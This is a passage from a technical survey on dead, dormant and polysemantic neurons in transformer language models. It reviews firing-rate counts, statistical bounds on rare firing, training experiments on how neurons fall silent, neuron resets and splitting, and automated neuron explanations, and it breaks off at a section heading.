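A positional neuron can be quiet for reasons unrelated to rare words or topics. A neuron that fires only at the first two positions fires on about 0.1% of tokens in 2,048-token texts, but on 1.6% in 128-token texts. Its firing rate therefore depends on how researchers divide up the data, and it looks dead if they start counting partway through each text.

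### Does each early concept have its own neuron?

Voita and colleagues explain the difference between early and late layers by the number of concepts per neuron. Early layers mostly represent shallow patterns, such as words and short phrases, which are few enough that many of them can have their own neurons in a large model. Later layers represent finer distinctions of meaning, which are too numerous for each to have its own neuron.

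This explanation fits the idea that layers differ in how much capacity they need, which is one way to reconcile dead neurons with superposition. As we would expect if that were true, the early OPT layers have many dead neurons alongside many that respond to only a few tokens. Low firing rates alone would be weak evidence for this idea, since rarely active neurons can still serve many features.

The explanation also doesn't account for why so many neurons are dead when most tokens have no detector. OPT's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so roughly 40,000 have no detector in the 66B model. Each layer of that model has 36,864 neurons, so a layer where 70% are dead has about 25,800 dead neurons. Perhaps the model handles the remaining tokens well enough without detectors, or perhaps training failed to make use of the dead neurons, but we can't tell which from firing counts.

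### Can a dead neuron ever fire?

Voita and colleagues leave open whether the dead neurons can never fire or whether they respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. They argue that rare patterns would further support their explanation, since even more neurons would then have specific concepts of their own. The distinction matters for redundancy because a neuron that can't fire can be removed with no effect, but the model might need one that detects a rare pattern.

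We can calculate how rare the patterns would have to be. Suppose a neuron fires on each token with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it stays silent for N tokens is (1 − p)ᴺ. The highest rate compatible with silence at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05

p ≈ 3/N = 3/20,000,000 = 1.5 in 10 million

According to Voita and colleagues, OPT's training data contained 180 billion tokens. At this rate, the neuron would fire about 27,000 times in that data. A pattern with 27,000 examples could well be worth learning, so silence on 20 million tokens is weak evidence that a neuron is useless.

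The bound applies to one neuron and is too high for a large group. If every dead neuron fired at a rate of 1.5 in 10 million, 95% of them would have fired at least once in the sample. For half of a group to stay silent, its members would need a rate of about 3.5 in 100 million. At that rate, each neuron would still fire about 6,200 times over the training data.

A larger sample could help separate the two possibilities. A neuron that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has an 82% chance of staying silent for 20 million tokens, but almost no chance of staying silent for a billion. If many apparently dead neurons are rare detectors, their number should keep falling as the sample grows. If it levels off, the remaining neurons are either truly dead or respond to something the data don't contain.

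#### Why the real bound is weaker

Tokens in real text aren't independent. An article about a rare chemical may name it 50 times, while most other articles never mention it. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) notes that the neurons active at one token tend to be active at other tokens in the same text.

In the extreme case, each text counts as a single observation. Suppose the 20 million tokens come from 10,000 texts of 2,000 tokens each. If a neuron fires in none of them, the same calculation shows only that it fires in fewer than about 3 texts in 10,000. The training data would contain 90 million texts of this length, so the neuron could fire in 27,000 of them. If it fired 50 times in each, it would fire 1.35 million times, 50 times the earlier figure.

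Missing domains are a more serious problem. A sample with no Korean poetry can't limit our estimate of how often a neuron fires on Korean poetry. Voita and colleagues used a varied sample, but it was much narrower than the training data. More text from the same sources would tighten the bound only for those sources.

### Skewed firing rates

*PowerInfer* (2023), a study of how to run large models on ordinary computers, found that neurons' firing rates roughly follow a power law, so that a minority of "hot" neurons account for most of the activity. The remaining "cold" neurons made up 74% of the neurons in OPT-30B, 57% in a version of Llama 2 70B with ReLU gates, and 31% in a version with the usual SwiGLU gates. In the first 24 of OPT-30B's 48 layers, fewer than 1% of neurons were active, which agrees with Voita and colleagues' findings for the first half of OPT models.

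Model size may affect how unevenly activity is spread across neurons. *ReLU² Wins* (2024) reports that the busiest 20% of neurons accounted for more than 80% of the activity in the lower layers of an OPT model with about 6 billion parameters, but found no clear group of especially active neurons in models with 1 billion parameters. It suggests that these models may be too small to have one, but does not establish that this is the reason.

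We would expect a skewed distribution from a layer of detectors for words and topics, because a few words are very common and most are rare. A mixture of useful neurons and barely trained ones could produce a similar curve, so its shape can't show whether the neurons that rarely fire are redundant.

### Counting without exact zeros

The method of Voita and colleagues does not apply directly to most current models, because activation functions such as SiLU and GELU almost never output exactly zero. Researchers who counted only exact zeros would find almost no dead neurons, so they have to choose another criterion.

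*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) calls a neuron dead if its value always stays between −0.1 and 0.1. For ReLU, the value must always be exactly zero. The paper examines the first, middle and last layers of several models on five datasets covering question answering, common-sense reasoning, toxic comments and film reviews.

| Model | Activation function | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
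|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | ReLU | 23.35% | 0.24% | 0.14% |
| Phi-2 | GELU, no gate | 21.51% | 0.00% | 0.01% |
| Llama-2-7B | SiLU gate | 0.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | SiLU gate | 0.02% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen2.5 3B and 7B | SiLU gate | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Singh and Sajjad suggest that the gated models have so few dead neurons because they use SiLU. Their neurons may really be more active, but the threshold may also account for part of the difference. GELU's output is within 0.1 of zero for any input below about −1.5, and SiLU's is for any input below about −3.5. At an input of −2, GELU gives −0.05 and SiLU gives −0.24. A neuron whose input is always −2 would therefore count as dead in Phi-2 but alive in Llama, even though its activation is constant in both.

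Singh and Sajjad also measured values directly after the activation function. In a gated block, this means they measured the gate value before it was multiplied by the other factor. Depending on that factor, a small gate value can still produce a large activation, or a large one a small activation.

Another approach compares each neuron with the rest of its layer. Szatkowski and colleagues sort a layer's activations by absolute size at each token and keep the largest ones until they make up a chosen share of the total. If that share is 90% and ten neurons have activations of 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the first three are kept and the other seven count as inactive. They use this rule to study activation sparsity, but we could also use it to find dormant neurons by recording how often each neuron is kept. The rule adapts to the scale of the layer's activations, but it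 always counts some neurons as active, even at tokens where the whole layer contributes little.

Neither rule accounts for the output weights. Multiplying the size of the activation by the length of the output vector, |aᵢ| × ‖dᵢ‖, gives the length of what the neuron adds to the residual stream. Unlike the activation alone, this product doesn't depend on the neuron's arbitrary scale, but it can't show whether later layers use what the neuron adds.

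Sokar and colleagues' dormancy score is based on averages, so it can hide rare but strong firing. To rank neurons in Qwen2.5 models, *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues, 2026) averages over each prompt instead of the whole dataset. This hides less, since an activation of 5 on one token of a 200-token prompt still gives that prompt an average of 0.025. But the paper then averages again over all prompts for a task, so a neuron that matters for only a few prompts can still rank low.

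Three hypothetical neurons show how much the choice of measure matters. Their layer has an average absolute activation of 0.1, and 5 is among its largest values.

| Neuron | Dormant if always within ±0.1 | Dormant if never among the activations that make up 90% of the total | Dormant if its addition is never longer than 0.1 | Dormant if its dormancy score is at most 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation 5 on one token in 100,000, otherwise 0; output vector of length 1 | Active | Active | Active | Dormant |
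| Activation 0.005 on every token; output vector of length 100 | Dormant | Dormant | Active | Dormant |
| Activation 5 on every token; output vector of length 0.001 | Active | Active | Dormant | Active |

The length of the vector a neuron adds to the residual stream is the best guide to how much it writes there, as long as researchers don't average this length over all tokens.

### Counts in models from 2025 and 2026

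No one appears to have published a survey like the one by Voita and colleagues for a leading open model from 2025 or 2026, with firing rates for every layer over tens of millions of varied tokens. Several recent studies provide partial evidence.

Some recent models still produce activations of exactly zero, so researchers could repeat the original count on them. *BitSparse* (2026) examined Nemotron-H-8B, an open model that uses the square of ReLU. On average, 92.73% of its feed-forward activations were zero, and this figure barely changed between batches of text. It measures activation sparsity, so we can't work out from it how many neurons are dead.

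Cetin and colleagues trained gated models with ReLU in the gate and a penalty on large activations. Over 30% of neurons did not fire on any of the roughly one million tokens in a training step. This bounds their firing rate at about 3 in a million, which is 20 times weaker than the bound from the OPT sample. The researchers also deliberately trained these models to be sparse, so the result may not apply to ordinary gated models. In a 1.5B model of this kind, the first two layers were the least active, but activity peaked within the first half of the network, all of which is quiet in OPT.

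The most direct counts in ordinary gated models come from Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*. They studied models trained with Muon, a widely used optimizer (the method that turns gradients into weight changes). They counted a neuron as dead if its typical activation (the root mean square, or RMS) was below 5% of the median for its layer and its share of the update that Muon would make to the layer's input weights was below 1% of the average share.

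In Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters, about 5,630 of 524,288 neurons (1.1%) met both conditions. They were concentrated in the early layers, and the share stayed below 0.1% after layer ten. Dewulf and colleagues repeated the count on four collections of text: two from the web, one of code and one of mathematics. About 99.8% of the dead neurons were dead on all four. The researchers conclude that these neurons contribute little in general and are not just specialised for a type of data missing from one collection.

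This is good evidence that the quiet neurons are not detectors for code or mathematics, but weaker evidence that they are not detectors for features that are rare everywhere. A neuron that fires on one token in 100,000 falls below the activation cut-off unless its activation on that token is at least about 16 times the layer's median RMS. It also receives little gradient because it rarely fires, so its share of the update may be small. Dewulf and colleagues call their analysis preliminary and acknowledge that it is hard to tell dead neurons from neurons that represent stable features once training is over.

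Dewulf and colleagues also examined Laguna-XS.2, a mixture-of-experts model. Most feed-forward layers in such a model consist of many smaller blocks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. The first layer of Laguna-XS.2 is an ordinary feed-forward block with 8,192 neurons, and about 28.5% of them were dead on every dataset. The experts had no dead neurons. Dewulf and colleagues attribute the difference to how the Muon optimizer handles weight matrices of different shapes. If they are right, the first-layer neurons are dead because of how the model was trained, not because the layer has few concepts to represent.

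In a mixture-of-experts model, a neuron can be silent because its expert didn't receive the token. If an expert receives one token in 16, a sample of 20 million tokens gives its neurons only 1.25 million chances to fire. It is therefore more useful to count how often a neuron fires on the tokens its expert receives. *Mixture of Neuron Experts* (2025) shows that even on those tokens, most gate values inside the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite are close to zero. These values measure activity on individual tokens, so they don't establish whether any neuron stays quiet across all of them.

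Missing domains could also distort counts in mixture-of-experts models more than in ordinary ones. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identified the neurons most associated with each of several domains in six models. Between 53% and 84% of the top 1% of neurons for a domain were in a tenth of the experts. A sample that leaves out one domain could therefore make a large part of a few experts look dormant.

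## Training experiments: where silent and shared neurons come from

Firing counts describe a network at one moment, usually after training. Researchers have studied how neurons fall silent or come to represent several features by changing how networks are trained and tracking their neurons during training.

### How a ReLU neuron dies

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that weight. Take a plain ReLU neuron with activation a = ReLU(x · u) and output vector d, and let e be the gradient of the loss with respect to the block's output. At one token, the gradients are:

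gradient for u = (e · d)x if x · u > 0, otherwise 0

gradient for d = ae

If x · u is negative on every training token, both gradients are zero and the neuron stops learning. In a gated block with a ReLU gate, a closed gate makes the gradients zero for all three sets of weights.

Only a change in x can then revive the neuron. Such a change is possible because x depends on the token vectors and all the earlier blocks, which training is still updating.

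SiLU and GELU neurons escape this strict form of death because their slopes are almost never exactly zero, but they can still get stuck at small values. At an input of −5, the slope is about −0.027 for SiLU and −0.000007 for GELU, so a GELU neuron there learns extremely slowly. The negative slope can also move a neuron in the wrong direction. SiLU reaches its lowest value at an input of about −1.3 and rises slightly to the left of it. If a higher activation would reduce the loss, gradient descent pushes a neuron at −5 further left, towards an activation of zero, instead of right, towards large positive values.

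### Neurons that switch off during training

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, observed neurons going silent in a small language model with six layers of 32,768 ReLU neurons. They counted a neuron as used if it fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens.

| Layer | Used in the first batch | Switched on during training | Switched off during training | Used at the end |
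|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.0% | 0.05% | 83.8% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 93.2% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 79.3% |
| 3 | 90.9% | 2.6% | 22.5% | 71.0% |
| 4 | 89.0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 73.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 8.5% | 10.6% | 86.1% |
| 6 | 87.5% | 12.2% | 3.8% | 95.6% |

The first layer lost most of its neurons, while nearly all the neurons that started out silent in the last layer switched on. Wild and Anderson suggest that neurons in later layers may revive more easily because the layers below keep changing their inputs.

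Few neurons switched off in the first 8,000 training steps, even though the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, peaked during them. Many switched off soon afterwards. Wild and Anderson take this as evidence that neurons switch off because of the features the model is learning. Neurons are usually thought to die by accident, when an unusual batch of data produces a large update that pushes a neuron's input permanently below zero, but in that case most deaths should occur when the learning rate is highest. Lowering the peak learning rate from the standard 0.003 to 0.001 still raised the share of neurons in use from 69.7% to 77.2%.

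In another test, the researchers took a batch of 8,192 tokens at step 50,000 of a million and forced every neuron that was silent on it to stay at zero from then on. This disabled about 30% of the neurons but made no statistically detectable difference to accuracy. Disabling the same share at random made performance collapse. However, a neuron that is silent on one batch could still fire on up to about 4 in 10,000 tokens. The disabled neurons could therefore have included some detectors for rare inputs, whose loss would barely affect average accuracy.

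Wild and Anderson tested whether the silent neurons were more than the model needed by training a second model, giving each layer only as many neurons as the first model had ended up using. A similar share of neurons fell silent in the second model, which should have used nearly all of them if the first model's silent neurons had been surplus. The first layer used 7,455 of 32,768 neurons (22.7%) in the first model and 1,364 of 7,455 (18.2%) in the second. The second model also performed substantially worse.

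This weakens the argument that dead neurons are evidence against superposition. That argument assumes that a crowded layer would use every neuron. Here, training left neurons silent in a model that would have benefited from more working neurons. However, the cuts affected every layer, so we can't tell which layers had too few working neurons.

### Sparse activation without structure in the data

Activation sparsity may also come from training. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) studied it in T5, a Google text model, with ReLU activations. At the start of training, about half of the activations were above zero, as expected from random weights. By the end, an average of 2.7% were above zero, with individual layers ranging from 1.1% to 12.0%.

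Few of these neurons were dormant. Over 409,600 tokens, every neuron in the first layer of a trained T5 fired at least occasionally, and 99% fired on more than 1% of tokens. Li and colleagues conclude that sparse activation doesn't mean many neurons can be removed, because different inputs use different neurons.

A natural explanation for the sparsity is that language has many features but only a few are present at any token, so a layer that detected them would be mostly silent. To test whether sparsity needs structured data, the researchers trained an image classifier, also a transformer with ReLU, on data with the structure removed.

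| Training data | Share of activations above zero |
|---|---|
| Real images, random labels | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels in place of images | Below 10% in every layer |
| Random pixels and random labels, never repeated | Nearly 10% to 20% in the middle layers; early layers sparser than with real data |

The last condition also rules out memorisation, because no example is repeated. Activity still fell far below the initial 50%.

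The low share of active neurons is therefore weak evidence that a layer contains detectors for the many features of language. The share would probably be similarly low without them, although Li and colleagues ran these controls only on images. The data still affected how sparse each layer became, and a token's meaning may influence which neurons fire, even if not how many.

#### Why training pushes activations down

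Li and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on the first steps of training. Suppose a network's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, and the loss is half the squared distance from a target y. The gradient with respect to the activation of neuron i is:

aᵢ(dᵢ · dᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ(dⱼ · dᵢ) − dᵢ · y

At the start of training, the output weights are random and unrelated to the target, so the second and third terms average to zero. The first term is positive for every active neuron, so lowering an active neuron's activation reduces the loss on average. An untrained neuron adds noise to the output, and the quickest way to improve the output is to reduce that noise. With ReLU, active neurons get pushed down, while silent ones receive no gradient to bring them back.

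Li and colleagues prove a similar result for the loss that language models use. Both proofs apply only while the output weights are still random, but in T5 the share of active neurons kept falling for some time before levelling off.

The same thing seems to happen with activation functions that don't output exact zeros. In BERT, an older text model from Google, the inputs to the activation function averaged zero at first and soon became negative, whether the function was ReLU, GELU or the sigmoid. All three output values at or near zero for very negative inputs. With tanh, which outputs values near −1 for those inputs, the network did not become sparse.

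In small networks with a single hidden layer, trained on random examples that never repeated, almost all activations went to zero because there was nothing to learn and training could only suppress noise. Li and colleagues also found that larger learning rates made these networks sparser, which fits the effect of the learning rate in Wild and Anderson's model. Szatkowski and colleagues cite later theoretical explanations, including a 2023 paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues, *SGD with large step sizes learns sparse features*, which also connects sparsity to the size of the updates.

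### More data has opposite effects on ReLU and SiLU

In *Sparsing Law*, Luo, Song and colleagues (2024) trained language models with 100 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using ReLU gates in one version and SiLU gates in another. They measured how many neurons contribute noticeably at each token, judging each neuron by the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream. They skipped the neurons with the smallest contributions, allowing the same relative error in every layer, until the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) rose by 1%, and counted the remaining neurons as active.

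With more training data, the active share fell in the ReLU models and rose in the SiLU models. Luo and colleagues fitted these curves, where D is the number of training tokens in billions:

ReLU: active share = exp(b − cD^α) + A₀

SiLU: active share = A₀ − c/D^α

The constants differ from model to model. A₀, the share the model would approach with unlimited data, was 6–8% for the ReLU models and 38–41% for the SiLU models. The fitted curve for the 1.2B SiLU model rises from about 32% at 10 billion tokens to 38% at 100 billion.

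The two versions performed about equally well. At 1.2 billion parameters, the ReLU model averaged 60.0% on tests of common sense and 53.2% on reading comprehension, while the SiLU model averaged 59.6% and 54.8%. But the SiLU models used about five times as many neurons per token, even though both versions were trained on the same data. This suggests that the structure of language alone doesn't determine how many neurons have to be active. The SiLU models may spread each feature over more neurons, as in distributed coding, but this experiment didn't examine features.

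*ProSparse* (2024) supports the same conclusion with an existing model, Llama 2 7B. It replaced the model's activation function with ReLU and trained it further with a gradually increasing penalty on activity. The resulting model had 89% activation sparsity and performed about as well as the original.

Luo and colleagues found that the share of active neurons kept changing after the loss had almost levelled off, and they think neurons were still specialising. These results suggest that counts of quiet neurons depend on how long a model has trained, although they concern activation sparsity rather than dormancy.

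### The OPT model without dead neurons

The OPT family provides an unplanned experiment on dead neurons. Voita and colleagues counted how often neurons fired and found dead ones in every OPT model except the 350M one. That model also applies layer normalisation at a different point, rescaling the residual stream after adding each block's output, whereas the other models rescale the input to each block.

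The exception suggests that architecture and training affect how many neurons die. If early layers had dead neurons only because text has few shallow patterns to detect, this change shouldn't matter much, since all the models learned from the same kind of text.

With only one such model, we can't be sure that layer normalisation is responsible. Unlike the others, the 350M model also starts from token vectors half as wide as its residual stream. And T5 normalises the input to each block, as most OPT models do, yet Li and colleagues found no dead neurons in it. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same model twice and change only the position of the normalisation.

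### Resetting dormant neurons

If silent neurons result from how training went, restarting them might make them useful. Sokar and colleagues tried this in deep reinforcement learning networks that learned to play Atari games. They identified dormant neurons by a score based on average activation.

The number of dormant neurons rose steadily during training. Sokar and colleagues suspected that changing targets were the cause, since a game-playing network learns partly from its own estimates of future rewards. They tested this on an image classifier. With fixed labels, the number of dormant neurons fell over time, but it jumped each time they reshuffled the labels during training. Changing inputs seemed to matter less, since networks that learned from a fixed set of recorded games still accumulated dormant neurons unless their targets were also fixed.

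Removing the dormant neurons didn't affect performance, so they were redundant at that point. But they may have reduced the network's ability to learn. When trained to copy a better player, a network with many dormant neurons did worse than a new network with random weights.

Their remedy, ReDo, regularly checks for dormant neurons, gives them new random input weights and sets their output weights to zero. A restarted neuron therefore adds nothing at first, so the network keeps what it has learned. But the neuron's activation is no longer stuck near zero, so its output weights receive a gradient (ae in the notation above). Once those weights have grown, its input weights can learn too. ReDo greatly reduced the number of dormant neurons, improved scores across 17 games and prevented the collapse in performance that occurred when the network made many more updates per step of play.

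A neuron can be useless in its current state even though the network would benefit if it worked. Removal experiments can detect that the neuron is useless now, but not that the network would benefit from a working one.

#### Does this carry over to language models?

Changing targets may not explain dormancy in language models, because a language model in pretraining predicts the next token of existing text, so its targets are fixed. Sokar and colleagues saw dormancy decline with fixed targets, but Wild and Anderson's model still lost most of its first-layer neurons under these conditions, so changing targets can't be the only cause.

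Their masking experiment matches the finding that dormant neurons can be removed harmlessly, but it doesn't test whether reviving them would help. The runs with different learning rates offer only indirect evidence, because the learning rate affects much more than dormancy. The standard rate, which Wild and Anderson had chosen because it performed best, left fewer neurons in use than the lower rates did, so keeping more neurons active is not enough to make a language model better. A direct test would reset silent neurons partway through pretraining and compare the result with an otherwise identical run.

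Resets may help language models more during reinforcement learning after pretraining, because their training data then changes as they improve. This is a guess based on the Atari results.

### Splitting shared neurons

Other experiments change how many features have to share a neuron. Widening a layer normally also adds parameters, which could improve performance apart from any effect of reduced sharing. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, avoided this problem by dividing a fixed number of weights among more neurons.

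The main example is a small ReLU network with 32 on/off inputs, divided into eight groups of four called clauses. The correct answer is "yes" if every input in at least one clause is on. A single neuron can detect a clause by giving its four inputs positive weights and adding a negative constant that keeps the neuron silent unless all four are on.

With eight neurons, the network reached 78.7% accuracy. The researchers then split each neuron in two, giving each half a different part of the input weights and a copy of the output weights, and removed the smallest weights to keep the total the same. After further training, accuracy was 99.4% if the split kept clauses together and 88.7% if it was random. The random split achieved about half the gain of the informed one in this example, although according to the paper's abstract, random splits "approximate" the gains from informed ones.

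In theory, random splits can help because they reduce collisions between clauses. Two clauses of k inputs collide on a neuron only if all 2k inputs reach it. Splitting each neuron into α parts cuts the expected number of collisions to about α^−(2k−1) of its original value, or 1/128 for two parts and four-input clauses. But random splits also break up clauses. If 32 inputs are divided into random halves, all four inputs of a given clause land in the same half only about 10% of the time. With eight neurons, there is a 43% chance that none of them keeps the clause's inputs together. The network then has to combine several neurons to compute the clause, which may be why random splits did worse here.

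Kong and colleagues see their results as support for superposition. Consistent with this, splitting generally helped more when there were more clauses per neuron, though with eight neurons the benefit levelled off beyond about 16 clauses. Splitting also improved image classifiers.

However, the main example fits accidental sharing at least as well. It has eight clauses and eight neurons, so each clause could have had its own neuron. Training didn't produce this arrangement, and the original network showed clear patterns for only four of the clauses. This resembles the toy models in which features share neurons by chance even though there are enough neurons for every feature. Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work, so we don't know how much sharing harms a language model's performance.

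A related method, *DUNE* (2026), splits a unit into parts that respond to different things and add up to the original. Splitting therefore doesn't change the model's behaviour, so the method can't show whether sharing a unit was harmful. The units it splits are coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, not neurons in the hidden layer. It has been applied to two small language models, Gemma 3 270M and Qwen3 0.6B.

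### Concepts that return after pruning

Neurons can also take on new features when other neurons are removed. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained DistilBERT, DistilGPT2 and GPT-2 to recognise names of people, places and organisations. They ranked all neurons by how differently each responded to place names and to other words, removed the top half, and trained the models again.

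In DistilBERT, removal reduced the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915. Place names had been most strongly represented in the last layer, but after retraining they were strongest in an earlier one. Some units then responded to both old and new concepts. The tokens that most strongly activated one unit originally included "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "1970". After two passes they included "Damascus" and "Maltese", and after eight they were "Maltese", "Malaysian", "Bronze", "Egyptian" and "Nordic".

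This example is weaker evidence of polysemanticity than it may seem, because the unit's old and new features may be related. "Egyptian" was already close to a place name, and Lo and colleagues found that concepts tended to return in units that had previously responded to something similar. The study also probably didn't examine the 3,072 hidden neurons in each feed-forward block, since it numbers units as though there were 768 per layer, which is the width of the residual stream in these models.

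It is also unclear whether the removed units were the ones that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, removing the place-name units lowered the F1 score from 0.434 to 0.385, while removing the same number of randomly chosen units lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219, so how strongly a unit responds to a concept is evidently not a measure of its importance for the task.

Removing half of the units creates a severe shortage, which could cause the sharing that follows. The sharing could also arise because retraining starts from the remaining units and adapts those closest to what is needed. In either case, good performance after pruning and retraining doesn't show that the removed units were redundant, because the remaining units may have learned their functions.

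## Reading a neuron's responses: how many concepts does it serve?

Lo and colleagues used the tokens that activated a unit most strongly to judge what it had learned. Most attempts to interpret a neuron start this way. Researchers run the model on a large body of text, collect the passages where the neuron's activation is highest, and describe what those passages have in common. They then check whether the description correctly predicts where the neuron activates in new text.

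This procedure can show how many concepts a neuron responds to if the neuron activates often enough to provide examples. It reveals nothing about dead neurons, which provide no examples, and rarely active neurons provide only a few.

### Automatic descriptions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) automated the procedure in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 first reads passages marked with one neuron's activations and writes a short description. Given only that description and some text, it then predicts the neuron's activation at each token. The score measures how closely these predictions match the real activations. The Decoder's article *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* gives an example of one description, "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

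OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. It reported that just over 1,000 of the descriptions (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8 and that the vast majority scored poorly. GPT-4 wrote worse descriptions than people did. The method also worked less well on larger models, possibly because later layers are harder to explain.

A neuron may score low because it responds to many concepts or to one that people have no word for, as OpenAI points out, or because GPT-4 missed the pattern. In later versions of the method, the score is a correlation. If a neuron responds equally strongly to K unrelated, equally common features and the description names only one, the correlation is about 1/√K even with perfect predictions for that feature. That is 0.71 for two features and 0.5 for four.

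A description's score barely drops when it omits a neuron's weaker responses. If the neuron's activation is 10 for one feature and 2 for each of ten others, a description of only the strong feature still scores 10/√(100 + 10 × 4) = 0.85. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is monosemantic.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied two stricter tests to the GPT-2 XL descriptions. It checked whether a neuron activates on all inputs that refer to the described concept and on no others, and whether changing the neuron's activation changes how the model handles that concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons they described had little or no effect on how the model handled the concept.

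### Several descriptions for one neuron

Newer methods can give a neuron more than one description. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to draft broad descriptions of the passages that most activate a neuron, then split those descriptions into single statements. A clustering program grouped the statements by meaning, and each group counted as one mode of the neuron. GPT-4o then revised each mode's description up to five times, using scores from a model that predicts activations. The ranges below cover four layers of each model.

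| Model | Average modes per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

These modes may be related concepts. For one Llama neuron, the method found three: the town name "Rolla", towns linked to notable institutions, and towns anywhere in the world. All three fit a neuron that detects place names, much as cats, dogs and foxes fit a detector for furry faces. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, call such neurons faceted and acknowledge that the line between faceted and polysemantic neurons is subjective. The number of modes therefore probably overstates how many unrelated concepts a neuron serves.

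Liu and colleagues also examined only the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer, so we can't tell from their results whether quiet neurons have more or fewer modes.

### Looking for a chosen feature

Sparse probing starts from a feature and looks for the neurons that represent it. Researchers label text by whether the feature is present, then fit a linear probe that predicts the label from a weighted sum of at most k neurons' activations. If the probe succeeds with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the feature in the test data. Gurnee and colleagues applied this method to over 100 features in seven open language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, all from the Pythia family.

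#### Compound words in early layers

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues probed for 21 compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose meaning differs from that of their parts. For every compound, they found many neurons that almost perfectly distinguished it from phrases containing only one of its words.

When tested on a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the 70M model responded to "factors" in "prime factors" and also to part of "International Coven". It takes a few such neurons together to identify a compound word. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in one layer whose summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

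Suppose "social security" activates each of three neurons at 2, while any other phrase activates one of them at 3 and the other two at 0. Each neuron responds more strongly to some other phrases than to "social security". But the three activations sum to 6 for "social security" and 3 for any other phrase, so a later layer can easily distinguish it from the rest.

Two-token phrases suit this kind of sharing because only one can end at any given token. In the toy model that stores two features in one dimension, errors occur only when both features are active at once, which never happens with these phrases.

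Superposition predicts both the shared neurons and the combined readout, but 21 compounds are far fewer than the thousands of neurons in a layer, so they don't show that features outnumber neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the total number of features must exceed the number of neurons, since GPT-3 probably knows about more people than its roughly five million neurons. This is plausible, but it is based on how much a model knows, not on a count of features in any layer.

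A probe may need several neurons to detect a concept even if the model doesn't represent that concept in superposition. The model might represent "athlete" with separate neurons for different sports, or "living female soccer player" with one neuron for each of the three properties. Researchers can check for the first case, because only one of the neurons activates for each athlete. The second case is harder to distinguish from superposition, because all three neurons activate together.

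Gurnee and colleagues also found indirect evidence in the weights. In an idealised model of phrase detection, neurons in superposition have large input weights and a large negative constant, which keeps them inactive unless the whole phrase is present. In the Pythia models, this pattern was much stronger in roughly the first quarter of the layers than in the rest.

If Gurnee and colleagues are right, many early neurons are both quiet and polysemantic, as the capacity argument would lead us to expect.

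This seems to conflict with Voita and colleagues' view that the early layers of OPT are quiet because they have few concepts to represent. But the studies may be compatible. OPT-66B is almost ten times as large as the largest Pythia model in the study, and few of its neurons are token detectors, so the others may well share phrases. Nobody seems to have counted both dead and heavily shared neurons in the same early layer, which would directly test Voita and colleagues' view.

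#### The French neuron

Gurnee and colleagues expected to find dedicated neurons for features that describe a whole passage, such as its language. These features matter for many predictions, which may justify giving each its own neuron, and several can be present at once, which makes them harder to tell apart if they share neurons. They used probes and found such neurons, mostly in middle layers, including ones for French, the programming language Go and US patent documents. The word "return" is common to many programming languages, but the Go neuron activates on it only when the code is in Go.

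To test whether the model uses these neurons, the researchers set one neuron at a time to zero on every token. Predictions got worse on the matching kind of text and hardly changed elsewhere. In the 70M model, with about 12,000 neurons, zeroing the French neuron raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the 6.9B model, with about 524,000, zeroing a French neuron raised it by only 0.2%.

The effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 44 times as many neurons. Two models can't establish a rule, but one possible explanation is that the larger model has several neurons for French, or separate neurons for different kinds of French text, so each one contributes less. Gurnee and colleagues describe a similar possibility for capital letters, where a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and online shouting. Either way, a clear detector in a large model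 may appear almost useless if researchers remove it alone.

The French neuron also activates on French names in other languages, and many of the neurons for programming languages do not activate on comments in the code. Gurnee and colleagues say these neurons seem monosemantic but that proving it is extremely difficult, because a neuron might also respond to a feature too rare to appear in the sample.

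#### How a probe can mislead

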